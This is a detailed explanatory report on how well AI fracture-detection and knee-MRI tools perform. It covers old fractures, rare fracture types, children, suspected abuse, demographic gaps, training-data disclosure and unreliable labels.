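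For fractures in general, each tool's AUC equals the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which happens when researchers calculate AUC from a single yes-or-no output. If the team calculated AUC the same way for multiple fractures and specificity was 90%, the AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 would correspond to sensitivities of about 38% to 57%.

The Munich study also found much lower sensitivities for fractures in general than other studies of the same products. In May, SimonMed announced results from one such study, which tested Rayvolve on 195,706 bone and joint examinations. SimonMed uses Rayvolve, and its chief medical officer was the senior author of that study.

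| Tool | Sensitivity in Munich | Specificity in Munich | Sensitivity in another study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayvolve | 79.5% | 90.3% | 97.4% (SimonMed) |
| BoneView | 75.6% | 92.3% | 90.4% (Gurabi and colleagues) |
| RBfracture | 60.9% | 93.6% | about 90% (Al Hajaj and colleagues) |

The patients, software versions and reference standards differed, so no single cause explains these gaps. One important difference is that Luiken and colleagues counted old fractures as well as new ones. In their study, 29.6% of patients had a fracture but only 13.7% had an acute one, so more than half of those with a fracture had only an old one. When they counted only acute fractures, RBfracture's AUC rose from 0.77 to at least 0.85, level with the other two tools. Some of its apparent misses must therefore have been old fractures, which an emergency doctor may not need the software to mark.

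### False alarms from old fractures

If the aim is to detect new fractures, a box around an old one is a false alarm. Bruun and colleagues tested their tool in children and in patients with worn joints, metal implants, casts or old fractures. Its accuracy mostly held up. The main exception was in patients with an old fracture, where specificity was 57% (49% to 65%), compared with 88% overall. In the hip and pelvis study, specificity fell from 86% to 29% (13% to 51%), which fits 17 false alarms among 24 patients who had an old fracture but no new one.

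A healed fracture can leave a step in the bone's outline, a bend or a dense line, any of which may resemble a new injury. A radiologist can look for the same mark on an earlier X-ray and check whether the patient has pain there. A typical fracture tool works mainly from the new images. Al Hajaj and colleagues recommend that developers make these tools compare new images with earlier ones and use information about the patient, including how the injury happened.

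If 40% of a group of elderly patients with old hip or pelvic fractures also have a new fracture, a positive result from software with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 29% raises the chance of a new fracture only to about 45%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the study's sensitivity figure is for all patients, not specifically those with old fractures. Still, a box on the image gives the doctor very little information if the software also marks seven in ten of the patients who have no new fracture.

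At Kettering, old fractures caused only four of the 58 false alarms, although the paper's abstract lists healed fractures among the main causes. Almost all the others came from worn joints, prostheses and growth plates, the areas of cartilage from which children's bones grow. However, a high false-alarm rate among patients with old fractures can still produce few false alarms in total if there are few such patients. In the sample of Bruun and colleagues, the width of the interval suggests that about 150 patients had an old fracture and no new one. They would account for roughly 65 of the tool's 220 or so false alarms, although they made up only about 8% of the patients without a new fracture. The problem will therefore be largest in hospitals with many elderly patients, who have had more time to accumulate old fractures.

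Metal plates and screws often accompany old fractures, and the evidence on how well AI tools handle them is mixed. The Danish tool performed well when metal was present, while Salzmann and colleagues reported that BoneView occasionally had difficulty with implants. Morton reports in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* that the Munich team singled out Rayvolve for its high sensitivity to fractures in bones with metal fixation. Findings about metalwork in one tool may therefore not hold for another.

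### Stress fractures, tumours and atypical femoral fractures

Some fractures are unusual because of their cause. Stress fractures develop when repeated loading, such as long-distance running, gradually cracks a healthy bone, or when ordinary loading cracks a weak one. Pathological fractures occur in bone weakened by disease, often a tumour. Atypical femoral fractures occur in the shaft of the thigh bone and are associated with long-term use of certain osteoporosis drugs. The word "atypical" is part of the injury's name, so one of these fractures can still look like most others of its type. All three types may be faint or invisible on the first X-ray.

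*Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (Atitallah, Ayena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies published between 2015 and 2026. Most concerned complicated breaks of the ribs, spine, pelvis and other bones, and only a few dealt with these three types. Sixteen of the 40 came from a single hospital. Eleven included an external test, and only one tested its model prospectively, on data researchers collected after planning the test.

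The best-studied type is the atypical femoral fracture. The review describes work by Schilcher and colleagues (2024), who used data from 1,073 patients at 72 hospitals to distinguish these fractures from ordinary breaks of the thigh bone. A network that used only X-rays detected 79.6% of the atypical fractures. Adding information from health records raised this to 90.3%, and raised AUC from 0.966 to 0.987. The gain makes medical sense because records can contain evidence about the cause that the image lacks, such as a patient's medicines. But the network could also learn to use the records as a shortcut that fails for patients without the usual history.

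The test used a broad sample from 72 hospitals, but it was not fully independent. Atitallah and colleagues include the study in their most thoroughly validated group, but note that the participating hospitals had contributed to the model's development. They call the benefit of adding records preliminary because it rests on one research group's data. An earlier study of the same fractures by Zdolsek and colleagues (2021) used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, and had no separate test set. Both studies sorted fractures into two types, a narrower task than a hospital tool faces. Their results don't show how often a general fracture tool would detect an early atypical fracture that is still only a faint line.

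The review's main example for fractures through tumours is a study by Kim and colleagues (2021), in which a model distinguished them from ordinary fractures at the hip. It is one of the few studies in the review that had data from several hospitals, an external test, a separate internal test set and a comparison with clinicians. The model performed similarly to or better than experienced doctors. This suggests that a model can learn a rare distinction when developers collect enough examples and train for it directly.

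A surgeon who fixes the bone without noticing the tumour may give the wrong treatment, and a box marking the fracture does not distinguish a fracture through a tumour from an ordinary one. BoneView has a separate output for focal bone lesions, which are localised abnormal areas in a bone, but high sensitivity for fractures does not show that the tool will also mark a lesion underneath one. Studies of ordinary fractures often can't show this either because, according to the review, several of them excluded pathological fractures.

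Stress fractures from overuse have the least evidence. The review's definition of atypical fractures includes them, but its breakdown of the 40 studies by fracture type lists none devoted to them. None of the studies used mainly MRI, which can show swelling inside a bone before a crack is visible on an X-ray. So if the software marks no fracture on the X-ray of a runner with shin pain, that result does little to rule out a stress fracture.

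Research models may also perform worse in hospitals than in studies. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis of 44 CT studies, found a pooled sensitivity of 88% for research models and 77% for commercial ones. It suggests that differences in testing may explain part of the gap, because all the studies of commercial tools used external data, while those of research models used both external and internal data.

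### Faint fractures of the femoral neck

The strongest evidence that models can detect difficult fractures comes from fractures of the femoral neck, the short section of bone between the shaft of the thigh bone and the ball of the hip joint. Doctors can easily miss a fracture there if the pieces have not moved apart. *Development and validation of a deep-learning model*, a study of these non-displaced fractures, cites misdiagnosis rates of 7% to 14% for hip fractures in general. If the fracture is missed and the patient keeps walking on the leg, the pieces may shift.

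In September, Nai-Feng Tian and colleagues in Wenzhou, China, published results for OccuNet, a model built specifically to find femoral-neck fractures. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures*, the study included 2,576 patients with suspected hip injuries from four hospitals. Every patient had a CT or MRI scan as well as an X-ray. The team trained the model on 810 patients and tested it on the other 1,766, including 1,006 from external test sets. Overall sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity was 98.8%.

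The hardest test involved 189 fractures that the first X-ray had not clearly shown but a scan had confirmed:

| Reader | Sensitivity for the 189 fractures |
|---|---|
| OccuNet | 94.7% |
| Radiologists | 86.2% |
| Emergency doctors | 68.8% |

The difference between OccuNet and each group of doctors was statistically significant. Most of these fractures must have left some trace on the X-rays. Otherwise, radiologists could have detected 86.2% of them only by calling most intact hips broken too. Most seem to have faint signs that someone can miss or doubt in ordinary practice but may find when looking for a hip fracture in a study. OccuNet detected those signs more reliably than the doctors did.

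BoneView, which covers most of the skeleton, also did well on this injury. Salzmann and colleagues compared its output with routine radiology reports for 197 non-displaced fractures. The reports were firmly positive for 160 fractures, doubtful for 22 and negative for 15. When doubtful readings were excluded, sensitivity was 99.0% for BoneView and 91.4% for the radiologists. When they were counted as detections, it was 99.0% for BoneView and 92.4% for the radiologists, and when they were counted as misses, it was 95.9% and 81.2%.

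Among the 116 patients with a fracture who also had CT on the same day, radiologists had been doubtful or wrong about 31. BoneView was firmly positive on 30 of those, and only CT revealed the other one. BoneView did much worse in earlier results for the scaphoid, detecting 61% of the fractures for which specialists needed CT. Its performance on faint fractures seems to depend on the bone. The femoral neck is larger than the scaphoid and fewer bones overlap it, which may make slight changes in its outline easier to detect.

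#### What CT and MRI labels may contribute

Tian's team knew from scans which training patients had a fracture, and this may have helped OccuNet learn signs that human readers often miss. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 X-rays of broken hips, and the original reports describe 100 of them as normal. If developers take their labels from those reports, training penalises the network whenever it gives one of the 100 a high fracture score, so it learns to ignore the faint signs in those images. With labels from CT or MRI, the network instead reduces its error by raising the scores of the same 100 images, so it learns to use those signs.

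OccuNet's high accuracy after training on data from only 810 patients fits this explanation, as BoneView's developers used 500,000 X-rays. But OccuNet only had to learn one injury, and its developers also pretrained it on X-rays with simulated faults such as blur and overexposure. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training the same network twice on the same images, once with labels from scans and once with labels from X-ray reports. BoneView is a general tool, so its strong results also suggest that fractures of the femoral neck may be relatively easy for models to detect.

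#### What case selection may contribute

The choice of patients could also explain part of these results. Everyone in the OccuNet study had a scan, and doctors tend to order scans when pain, a fall or an uncertain X-ray makes them suspect a fracture. People with mild symptoms and an apparently normal X-ray often go home without a scan, so such a study will include few of them. If their fractures are fainter, OccuNet's sensitivity among all patients with a hip injury would be lower than 94.7%.

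Salzmann and colleagues made the task harder by excluding displaced fractures, but easier by excluding other pelvic fractures and fractures around implants. Only 62 of the 197 X-rays counted as fracture-free had a same-day CT scan. The rest usually had no CT scan to confirm the discharge diagnosis of bruising, so some of these hips may have had fractures that everyone missed.

The Danish hip and pelvis study gives some idea of how these results carry over to consecutive patients. Its tool still detected 95% of femoral neck fractures, although these included displaced ones, which are easier to see. Specificity was 86%, compared with about 99% for OccuNet and BoneView in the selected groups. In *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (2026), another product had a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of only 73% (67% to 80%). The products and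 patients differ, but high sensitivity at the hip seems more consistent across studies than very low false-alarm rates.

A patient whose symptoms strongly suggest a fracture would still need a CT or MRI scan, even with a model as accurate as OccuNet. Earlier studies cited in AuntMinnie's report found that about 40% of patients with a negative or unclear hip X-ray had a fracture on CT or MRI. Among 1,000 such patients, a model with a sensitivity of 94.7% would miss about 21 of the 400 fractures. If its specificity stayed at 98.8%, it would correctly clear about 593 of the other 600 patients. About one in 29 of the patients it cleared would therefore have a broken hip.

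## Patients and hospitals that training data under-represent

Most of the X-rays used to train fracture tools come from adults with ordinary bones. The tools can do worse on patients whose bones look different. The most detailed measurements of this effect come from children with a rare disease.

### Children with brittle bones

Osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, is a genetic condition that affects about one person in 10,000. After repeated breaks, a child's bones can look so unusual that doctors who rarely see the condition miss new fractures. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested Smarturgences on 48 children with the disease at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Its maker, Milvue, had not trained the tool specifically for such patients.

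The children had 107 examinations of the limbs and pelvis, with 336 images. Two senior paediatric radiologists, who could look at earlier X-rays and clinical details, marked 206 fractures as the reference standard. Seven other radiologists with paediatric experience then read all the images without that information, first without the tool and again eight weeks later with the tool's boxes in view.

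| | Tool alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per examination | 74.8% | 83.4% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity per examination | 86.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Specificity per examination | 57.1% | 76.5% | 88.8% |
| Sensitivity per fracture | 61.2% | 79.9% | 77.1% |
| False alarms, counted per fracture | 62 | 58.6 on average | 36.4 on average |

With the tool, radiologists judged more examinations correctly but marked fewer of the individual fractures. This can happen because an examination counts as positive if it has at least one mark. Suppose a radiologist correctly marks three fractures in one child's leg and wrongly marks one in the leg of another child who has none. After seeing the tool's output, the radiologist deletes one of the correct marks and the wrong one. Sensitivity per fracture drops from three out of three to two out of three. But the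 first child's examination is still correctly positive and the second's is now correctly negative, so accuracy per examination rises from one out of two to two out of two.

The counts of changed decisions fit this account. In the second round, the average radiologist deleted marks on 25 real fractures and added marks on 19 others, a net loss of about six. Sensitivity per examination still rose, so many of the deleted marks must have been in examinations that kept another mark.

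Changes that radiologists made in agreement with the tool were much more reliable when they added a mark than when they deleted one. The average radiologist's added marks were right about 13 times out of 14, but about 16 of the 35 deletions removed a real fracture. Most of the radiologists resisted the tool's worst errors. In the first round, at least five of the seven disagreed with the tool in 86 instances. They were right in 76 of these, including 52 fractures that the tool had missed.

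The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the tool, because everyone read without it first and with it second, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Counted per image, the whole net gain came from changes that agreed with the tool's output. However, radiologists who improved through practice alone would also have agreed with the tool more often, because it was right on 82% of the images. A group of radiologists who read twice without the tool would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

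Of the 206 fractures, 166 were already healing, and the children came from a specialist clinic, so the results are weak evidence of how well the tool would detect a fresh break in an emergency department. The scoring was fairly strict, since a box had to overlap the reference box by at least 40% to count as detecting a fracture.

Pauling and colleagues cite an earlier study of 478 children in which the same product had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 84.6%. They attribute the lower figures at Great Ormond Street mainly to the disease. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of children with ordinary bones. Such a group would be hard to assemble because, for example, children with brittle bones often break the middle of the thigh bone, which healthy children seldom do outside major accidents.

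### Growing bones

A model can also misread X-rays of children who have no bone disease. On an X-ray, a growth plate appears as a dark line across the bone. According to *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, these lines mimic fractures. Bone nuclei, the small islands where cartilage is turning into bone, resemble avulsions, chips of bone that a ligament or tendon has pulled off. Normal X-rays also look different as children grow, so a model needs training examples from every stage of growth.

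Children's softer bones also break in ways that adult bones rarely do. One side of a bone may crumple slightly (a buckle fracture), or the whole bone may bend without a visible crack (a bowing fracture).

Altmann-Schneider, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, compared three commercial tools on 3,013 injured children aged 2 to 17 in Zurich. The maker of a fourth, Rayvolve, declined to take part. Each cell below gives sensitivity with doubtful outputs counted as fractures, followed by sensitivity with only firm outputs counted:

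| Tool | Lower leg | Forearm | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | 91.8% / 85.9% | 93.5% / 90.0% | 90.7% / 83.9% |
| Milvue Suite | 90.0% / 89.7% | 94.7% / 93.4% | 91.6% / 89.8% |
| RBfracture | 88.4% / 80.3% | 92.9% / 86.6% | 87.5% / 72.8% |

Elbow sensitivity ranged from 72.8% to 91.6%, but much of that range comes from how the researchers counted doubtful outputs. When they counted these as fractures, the tools detected about the same share of fractures at the elbow as in the lower leg. The tools also gave more false alarms at the elbow, where specificity was 80% to 87%, compared with 94% to 99% elsewhere. This may be because the elbow has several ossification centers that appear at different ages, which the tools could mistake for fractures in normal elbows.

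The averages also hide large differences between types of fracture. Complete breaks of the upper arm bone just above the elbow made up 45% of the elbow fractures, and every tool detected more than 98% of them. Given the overall figures, RBfracture can have detected at most about 79% of all other elbow fractures, and Milvue Suite at most about 86%. RBfracture detected only 57.7% of buckle fractures above the elbow, whereas BoneView detected over 90%. All three tools did poorly on avulsions from the bony bump on the inner side of the elbow, and none consistently detected bowing fractures of the forearm.

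Some elbow fractures show only indirectly, when fluid in the joint pushes a pad of fat away from the bone. Doctors treat such an injury like a visible fracture. Milvue Suite detected 82.3% of displaced fat pads at the back of the elbow, RBfracture detected 73.6% and BoneView detected 40.6%.

These results are compatible with the high averages in the wider literature. *Convolutional neural networks in paediatric fracture detection* (Pervez, Hasan and Norrish, 2026) pooled 11 studies of children's limb fractures and found a sensitivity of 92% (95% interval 89% to 94%) and a specificity of 90% (85% to 94%). Most were single-hospital studies, and six of the 11 had only an internal test. The pooled figures also depend mostly on common fractures, which the Zurich tools detected well too.

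Many studies leave out the children whose images would be hardest for a model to read. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* (Calleja, Muscat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies, several of which excluded limbs in plaster and fractures typical of abuse. In one study that included casts, the Smarturgences model had a specificity of 54.5% in children with a cast and 95.5% in those without.

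#### A dislocation the software may not have checked for

In *Small lesion–high risk*, Pape, Deffaa and colleagues (2025) in Leipzig tested a later version of Smarturgences on 125 children with uncommon injuries that can lead to lasting harm and lawsuits if doctors miss them. It detected all 24 fractures of one type at the top of the shinbone, but 19 of 26 fractures on the outer side of the elbow, the lowest score for any injury in children.

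Another 52 children had a Monteggia injury, in which the ulna (the forearm bone on the little-finger side) breaks and the top of the radius slips out of the elbow joint. The tool detected 81% of the broken ulnas but only one of the 52 dislocations. The dislocation is more important to detect, because a child whose radius stays out of place can lose movement in the elbow.

Pape and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few of these dislocations, but they also report that the software had classified the images as forearms rather than elbows, which may be the better explanation. In Zurich, Milvue's software filtered images by joint and checked only 373 of 2,424 forearm cases for dislocation. It detected all of the few dislocations among those 373, and 31 of 48 on elbow X-rays. If the software never checks for dislocations on images it has labelled "forearm", adding dislocations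 to the training data won't help much, and Milvue would need to change which images the software checks.

### Babies and suspected abuse

Fracture tools have the least evidence for the youngest children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied models designed for adults to children without adapting them. All but two found a drop in performance, and the drop was largest in children aged two and under. It may be a different size for fracture tools, because most of the studies concerned chest or organ scans rather than broken limbs, and commercial fracture tools usually have some children in their training data.

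Fractures in babies matter particularly because they can be the main sign of physical abuse. Doctors who suspect abuse order a skeletal survey, a set of about 20 X-rays covering the whole body. Evans, Chanian and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse*, ran BoneView on surveys of 16 children in Sheffield. The children's median age was 2.4 months, while regulators have authorised BoneView only for patients aged two and over. It detected about 46% of 75 fractures. It detected eight of the 28 classic metaphyseal fractures, which are small breaks near the growing end of a long bone that are typical of abuse.

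The researchers had expected a low score because Gleamer's training data contained few children under two. They then worked with the company to retrain a single model based on BoneView. They took 329 surveys with fractures and 329 without, kept a fifth for testing, and added the rest to Gleamer's existing data. Sensitivity rose from 44% to 52% and specificity from 61% to 67%. For rib fractures, sensitivity rose from 8% to 23%, with an interval from 0% to 49%.

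All of these gains are within the margin of error. The AUC rose from 0.46 to 0.55 under strict scoring, in which a survey with fractures counted as correct only if the model marked every one. That is much harder than noticing that something is broken, so an AUC near 0.5 does not necessarily mean the model was guessing. The retrained model still missed at least one fracture in about half of the surveys with fractures, and a child sent home after a missed sign of abuse may be injured again.

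Evans and colleagues cite a narrower model that did better, a network by Tsai and Kleinman that checked only the lower end of the shinbone for classic metaphyseal fractures. It had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 96%. Its data included only 35 infants with such fractures, all from one hospital. As with OccuNet, a model trained to detect one injury in one part of the body seems to need far fewer examples than a general tool, but it can check only part of a skeletal survey, which covers every bone.

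### From India to the Netherlands

In *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization*, Ruitenbeek, Sahil and colleagues (2025) tested a fracture-detection tool on 14,311 X-rays from a hospital in Rotterdam. The Indian company Qure.ai, which employs several of the researchers, had trained the tool on nearly 1.6 million X-rays of adults from Indian medical centres, and the researchers did not change it for this test. Its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.96 in an earlier test on Indian images, and its sensitivity and specificity were both 87.1%.

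This is a small drop for such a large change of setting, and differences between the patients may not have caused it. The Dutch test used one randomly chosen image per examination, so the tool could not check a second view for a fracture. The two tests also defined the correct answers differently. On the other hand, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. If they chose it on the Dutch images, the test could not have revealed a shift in scores like the one that made the Adelaide hip model miss a quarter of the fractures at Stanford.

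The tool had familiar weaknesses. Its AUC was 0.95 for hips but only 0.85 for elbows, 0.84 for hands and 0.83 for ribs. It was also much better at recognising that an image contained a fracture than at locating it. Its boxes matched 60% of recent fractures overall but only six of 88 rib fractures, even though a slight overlap counted as a match. Some boxes failed because they were much larger than the reference box, though a doctor might still find them useful.

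Performance can vary between hospitals in neighbouring countries. RBfracture's sensitivity for wrist and hand fractures was 75% at one of three European hospitals and 91% to 94% at the other two, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*.

No one appears to have published a test of a commercial fracture tool in a low-income country. The Rotterdam result is no substitute for such a test, because it comes from a well-equipped university hospital where specialists check image quality. Clinics with older machines and few radiologists might benefit most from a fracture tool, but their images may also differ most from its training data.

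### Sex, ethnicity and bone density

Published results for fracture tools rarely compare groups of patients other than age groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, looked for such comparisons in studies of commercial radiology software. The studies of fracture tools they list up to 2023 gave results by age, but only one also gave them by sex and none by ethnicity. Such reporting has not become more common, according to Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*. No later study seems to have reported a fracture tool's accuracy by ethnicity.

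Studies also seem not to report results by bone density, although many older patients with fractures have osteoporosis. Thin bone looks darker on an X-ray than healthy bone, so a dark crack line may stand out less. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, a review of 58 studies on predicting osteoporosis, found that the vast majority focused on postmenopausal women and that people of African, South Asian and Latin American descent were heavily under-represented.

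The nearest evidence on bones and joints comes from the knee. *Learning Unbiased Image Segmentation* (2023) found differences by race and sex in a model that outlines the bones on knee X-rays, and reduced them by changing how the model was trained. *A Multi-Site Study on AI-Driven Pathology Detection and Osteoarthritis Grading* (2025) reports almost no difference between the sexes for a model that detects knee disease, with a sensitivity of 96.5% in men and 95.8% in women. However, its results for four age bands match those for four X-ray machine manufacturers to within 0.1 percentage points on every measure. Two unrelated ways of dividing patients would not normally agree so closely, so these figures need confirmation.

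Researchers have studied chest X-rays much more thoroughly, and they do find gaps between patient groups there. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the rate at which a model missed findings differed between men and women by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, it differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48.

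*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) suggests that using the same threshold for every group may explain some of these gaps. At the shared threshold, the false-alarm rates of 117 chest X-ray models differed between racial groups within one hospital, but the AUCs did not differ significantly. In most of the models, a group with fewer false alarms also had more missed findings. If a shared threshold has the same effect in fracture tools, a study that compares only the groups' AUCs will not detect it.

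### What makers disclose

When a model has no published results for a group of patients, a hospital might at least want to know whether the training data included them. Makers mostly publish the number of images and where they came from. Altmann-Schneider and colleagues list more than 300,000 X-rays from over 60 radiology departments for BoneView, more than 450,000 from over 1,300 departments for RBfracture, and about 122,000 annotated sets from French centres for Milvue Suite. These descriptions don't include the patients' ethnicity or bone diseases, or how many were infants.

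Pauling and colleagues had to write to Milvue to learn the ages of the patients in Smarturgences' training data. Children up to 12 made up 8.2% of the data and people aged 13 to 25 another 13%, although Milvue sets no lower age limit for the product. If the 8.2% applies to all of the roughly 600,000 X-rays, that is about 49,000 images. A random sample of 49,000 children would include about five with osteogenesis imperfecta. The real number may be higher because these children have so many X-rays, but Milvue hasn't published enough for a hospital to find out.

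Official documents add little information about these patients and hospitals. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* that about 60% of the intended-use statements for AI devices on the FDA's list did not mention age. In Japan, none of the products covered by *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* came with results by age, sex or ethnicity, and only three had results for different makes of scanner.

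If only the overall sensitivity is known, simple arithmetic gives the worst case for a group. Walston and colleagues assume that every missed finding falls within that group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of the patients with the finding.

A tool that detects 90% of fractures overall could still miss every fracture in a group that has 10% or less of them. Its sensitivity could be as low as about 29% in a group with 14% of the fractures, and as low as 80% in a group with half of them.

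## Cartilage and tendon findings on MRI

CT or MRI can usually confirm or rule out a fracture that is unclear on an X-ray. Damage to cartilage, ligaments and tendons is harder to confirm because MRI is already the main scan for it. MRI findings are usually checked by arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the joint with a small camera, but this is done only in patients who have surgery. Researchers therefore train many models for these tissues on experts' readings of MRI scans, and often test the models against such readings too.

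### Why the labels are less certain

Cartilage, the smooth layer that covers the ends of the bones in a joint, is only a few millimetres thick in the knee. *Artificial intelligence in the biomechanics of knee osteoarthritis* (2026) explains that cartilage loss is hard to locate and measure consistently because cartilage has thin boundaries and the defects are small and local. Results also vary with the MRI sequence, the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright.

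Doctors grade cartilage damage from 0 (normal) to 4 (worn through to the bone), whereas a bone is usually either broken or not. According to *Risk factor for knee cartilage damage*, grade 1 means softening or shallow cracks, grade 2 reaches less than halfway through the cartilage, and grade 3 reaches more than halfway. A yes-or-no label needs a cut-off on this scale. That study counted damage from grade 2 upwards, so a knee with a shallow crack would be negative there but could be positive in another study. MOAKS, a score often used in knee MRI research, records only two depths: any loss and full-thickness loss. In *Capturing deep partial-thickness cartilage loss with semiquantitative scoring*, Altahawi, Lartey and colleagues (2025) proposed a third level for deep defects that stop short of the bone, which the standard score groups with shallow ones.

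Experts often disagree when they grade cartilage damage. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, with 0 meaning that two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 meaning that they always agree. In *Higher Accuracy of Arthroscopy Compared to MRI*, a study of cartilage damage in patients with ankle fractures, kappa between two MRI readers ranged from 0.14 to 0.42, depending on the part of the joint. The MRI grades showed no agreement with the grades from arthroscopy. Experts also disagree when they view the cartilage directly. In *Reliability and Accuracy of the Outerbridge Classification in Staging of Cartilage Defects*, three observers graded defects on arthroscopic images, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.24 to 0.70.

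Routine MRI readings can also be wrong in a consistent direction. A review, *A Multimodal Diagnostic Algorithm for Focal Knee Chondral Defects*, cites evidence that MRI shows early cartilage damage poorly and often underestimates deeper damage. The largest comparison concerns the scapholunate ligament, which joins two of the small wrist bones. *Diagnostic accuracy of standard practice wrist MRI for scapholunate ligament injuries* set routine MRI results beside arthroscopy in 864 cases:

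| | Damaged at arthroscopy | Intact at arthroscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged on MRI | 79 | 60 |
| Intact on MRI | 109 | 616 |

MRI detected only 79 of the 188 injuries (42%). A model trained to reproduce these MRI readings perfectly would have a sensitivity of 100% when tested against the readings, but only 42% when tested against arthroscopy.

Using arthroscopy as the reference standard can overstate sensitivity, because the decision to operate depends partly on the MRI. Suppose 100 patients have a torn tendon and MRI shows 70 of the tears. Surgeons operate on 60 of those 70 patients, but on only five of the 30 whose scans looked normal. Among the 65 patients who had surgery, MRI detected 60 tears, which gives a sensitivity of 92% when the true figure is 70%.

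### Cartilage results from a 23-condition knee model

The knee model built by Vuskov and colleagues is a good test case because they published a separate result for each of its 23 conditions. The 3,121 examinations for training and internal testing came from a private practice in Cologne. Medical students took the labels from reports by three radiologists there, and two other radiologists reviewed the labels. The external test used 458 examinations from the university hospital in Aachen, where 14 radiologists had written the reports.

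| Cartilage | Share of Cologne examinations with damage | AUC in Cologne | AUC in Aachen |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shin bone | 23% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| On the thigh bone | 42% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Behind the kneecap | 38% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

All three drops were statistically significant. Cartilage damage was common at both hospitals, so rarity does not explain them. The hospitals used different scanners, and 53% of the Aachen examinations followed an injury, compared with 26% in Cologne.

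The radiologists' reporting habits probably differed too. In Cologne, 12.1% of examinations were labeled as showing damage other than a tear to the lateral collateral ligament, which is on the outer side of the knee. In Aachen, only 0.7% were, although that hospital saw more injured patients and a larger share of them had torn the ligament. If radiologists in the two places also used different standards for cartilage damage, the model would score lower in Aachen because it applied the Cologne standard.

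For some clearer findings, the AUC did not drop. It rose from 0.91 to 0.94 for excess joint fluid and stayed at 0.89 for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament. But it fell from 0.93 to 0.85 for Baker's cysts (fluid-filled swellings behind the knee) and from 0.95 to 0.88 for tears of the medial collateral ligament, on the inner side of the knee. Both are fairly distinct on MRI, so vague labels can't be the only reason for the drops.

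### Does rarity explain the weak results?

If a shortage of examples were the main problem, the model should do better on conditions with more of them. Across the 23 conditions, the number of positive examinations in Cologne had almost no relation to the AUC there. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, is about 0.1. The model recognised reconstructed anterior cruciate ligaments with an AUC of 0.99 from 159 examples, but managed only 0.61 for degeneration of the medial meniscus with 546. (The menisci are two crescent-shaped cushions between the thigh bone and the shin bone.)

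A fairer test compares tears with other damage to the same structure. The scans, network and surrounding anatomy are then the same, and mainly the type of damage differs:

| Structure | Tears: examples | Tears: AUC | Other damage: examples | Other damage: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament | 162 | 0.89 | 391 | 0.77 |
| Medial collateral ligament | 83 | 0.95 | 237 | 0.72 |
| Medial meniscus | 892 | 0.88 | 546 | 0.61 |
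| Lateral meniscus | 264 | 0.84 | 403 | 0.76 |
| Lateral collateral ligament | 15 | 0.64 | 379 | 0.72 |

The model recognised tears better than other damage in four of the five structures, and in three of those four, tears were also the rarer of the two. It did not do so for the lateral collateral ligament, which had only 15 tears. Vuskov and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so the model trained on about 12 of them in each round. Rarity therefore seems to matter when examples are extremely few, though the interval for the AUC on these tears (0.53 to 0.75) is too wide to be sure. With 80 or more examples, how distinct the damage looks and how consistently radiologists report it seem to matter more.

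Rarity can also make labels worse. The data contained only 63 examinations with any damage to the posterior cruciate ligament, at the back of the knee. To have enough examples, Vuskov and colleagues put tears and milder changes under one label, and the model's AUC was 0.57, the lowest of all. Tears of this ligament are not hard to see. In *Clinical implementation of sixfold accelerated deep learning*, a study of a faster type of knee MRI, human readers identified them with an AUC of 1.00, measured against arthroscopy. The model probably did badly because it had few examples and the label covered very different images.

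For the other conditions with weak results, it is difficult to tell whether poor labels or faint signs are responsible. Vuskov and colleagues point out that degeneration and milder ligament damage have subtle signs, lack clear diagnostic criteria and can resemble normal ageing. Radiologists disagree most about findings like these, so the labels are least reliable for the images that are hardest to read. The human readers in the faster-MRI study also had the most trouble with cartilage, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.99 for anterior cruciate ligament tears. Researchers could measure the effect of the labels only by training the same network on two sets of labels, as with the hip-fracture model OccuNet.

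The model's weakness on some conditions also affected the residents who used it. Two first-year and two final-year radiology residents read 50 of the Aachen examinations, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with the model's answers already filled in. Sensitivity rose from 53% to 73% for the first-years and from 72% to 78% for the final-years, while specificity fell by three or four percentage points. Red marks flagged the conditions on which the model was weak. Even so, when a first-year's original answer on one of those conditions differed from the model's, they switched to the model's answer 78% of the time, and only half of those switches were correct.

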